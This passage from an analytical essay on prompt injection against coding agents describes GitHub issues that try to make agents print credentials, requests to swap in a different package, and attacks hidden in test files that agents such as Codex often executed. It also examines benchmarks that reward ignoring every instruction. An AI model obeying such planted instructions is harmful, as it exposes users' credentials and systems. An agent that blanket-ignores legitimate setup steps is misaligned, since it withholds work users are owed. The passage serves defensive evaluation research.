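The requests also differ in how plausible they are. Many of the GitHub attackers wanted an agent to print its credentials, which has no plausible connection to labelling an issue. In PackHallu, the request is to use one package in place of another, which many legitimate teams also ask for. A more capable model can reason better about whether a request makes sense, but a plausible request gives it fewer clues unless it looks up the package.

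In CIPR, there may be no conflicting instruction. The user asks the agent to run the tests, and the tests contain the attack. A model could rank every source perfectly and still run the code. Checking the code first or running it where it can't reach anything valuable would help, but Codex with GPT-5.4 often failed to stop the attack even after reading the file.

A low attack success rate is less reassuring when attackers make many attempts. A project that attracts one copied attack a year can reasonably focus on the result of a single attempt, but the maintainers of a prominent AI project should care more about the chance that at least one of several hundred revised attempts works.

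The optimists are right about many crude attacks from outsiders, and a project that uses a small, old model for triage could probably reduce its risk by switching to a better one. Their case is much weaker for instructions in trusted files and for harmful code that runs because of the user's own request. The sceptics' case is also weaker than it first looks, because greater capability didn't make models easier to attack in the competition, and Terra did its work without obeying any of the 43 attacks.

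### Tests that reward ignoring everything

All this evidence concerns attacks, but telling the two kinds of instruction apart also means following the legitimate ones. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 injected instructions and no legitimate ones. An agent that ignores every instruction in a file gets a perfect score, while one that obeys three of the 100 scores lower. If the benchmark also contained 100 legitimate setup steps and warnings, the first agent would follow none of them and the second might follow 95. Most developers would prefer the second agent for everyday work, though perhaps not for a job where it has the credentials to publish a release.

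A test of resistance to injection can reward a model for ignoring all instructions in files. Checking that the agent completes the user's task corrects for this only if the task depends on such instructions. AgentDojo checks completion, but its harmless tool outputs mostly contain data rather than instructions. Training can also reward ignoring legitimate instructions, so OpenAI's researchers added tasks that penalised needless refusals.

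All 43 posts in the replay contained attacks, so Terra's clean record shows that it could do the visible task and disregard hostile hidden text. It doesn't show whether Terra would have followed OpenHands' hidden request to leave the human section of a form alone. OpenAI's injection results for Astra likewise don't include how often the model ignored legitimate instructions in files.

CIPR comes closer to a mixed test. In two thirds of the runs, the agent also received legitimate skill files collected from public repositories. Zhu and colleagues reported how often the agent both finished the task and avoided the attack, so an agent that did nothing would score zero. Adding ordinary skill files lowered that share from 46.3% to 37.1%, mostly because the agent finished fewer tasks. But Zhu and colleagues didn't measure whether the agent followed the skill files, and it never had to choose between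 a legitimate sentence and an injected one that looked the same. AlignSentinel included instructions that served the user's task, but it tested a detector rather than an agent.

The near-twins in the GitHub census would be good material for a fuller test. One thread could contain an approval marker from the project's own bot and another an exact copy posted by a stranger, with both account names available for the agent to look up. The agent could reliably pass both only if it or its software checked who posted each marker, since ignoring all markers would fail the first thread and obeying them all would fail the second.
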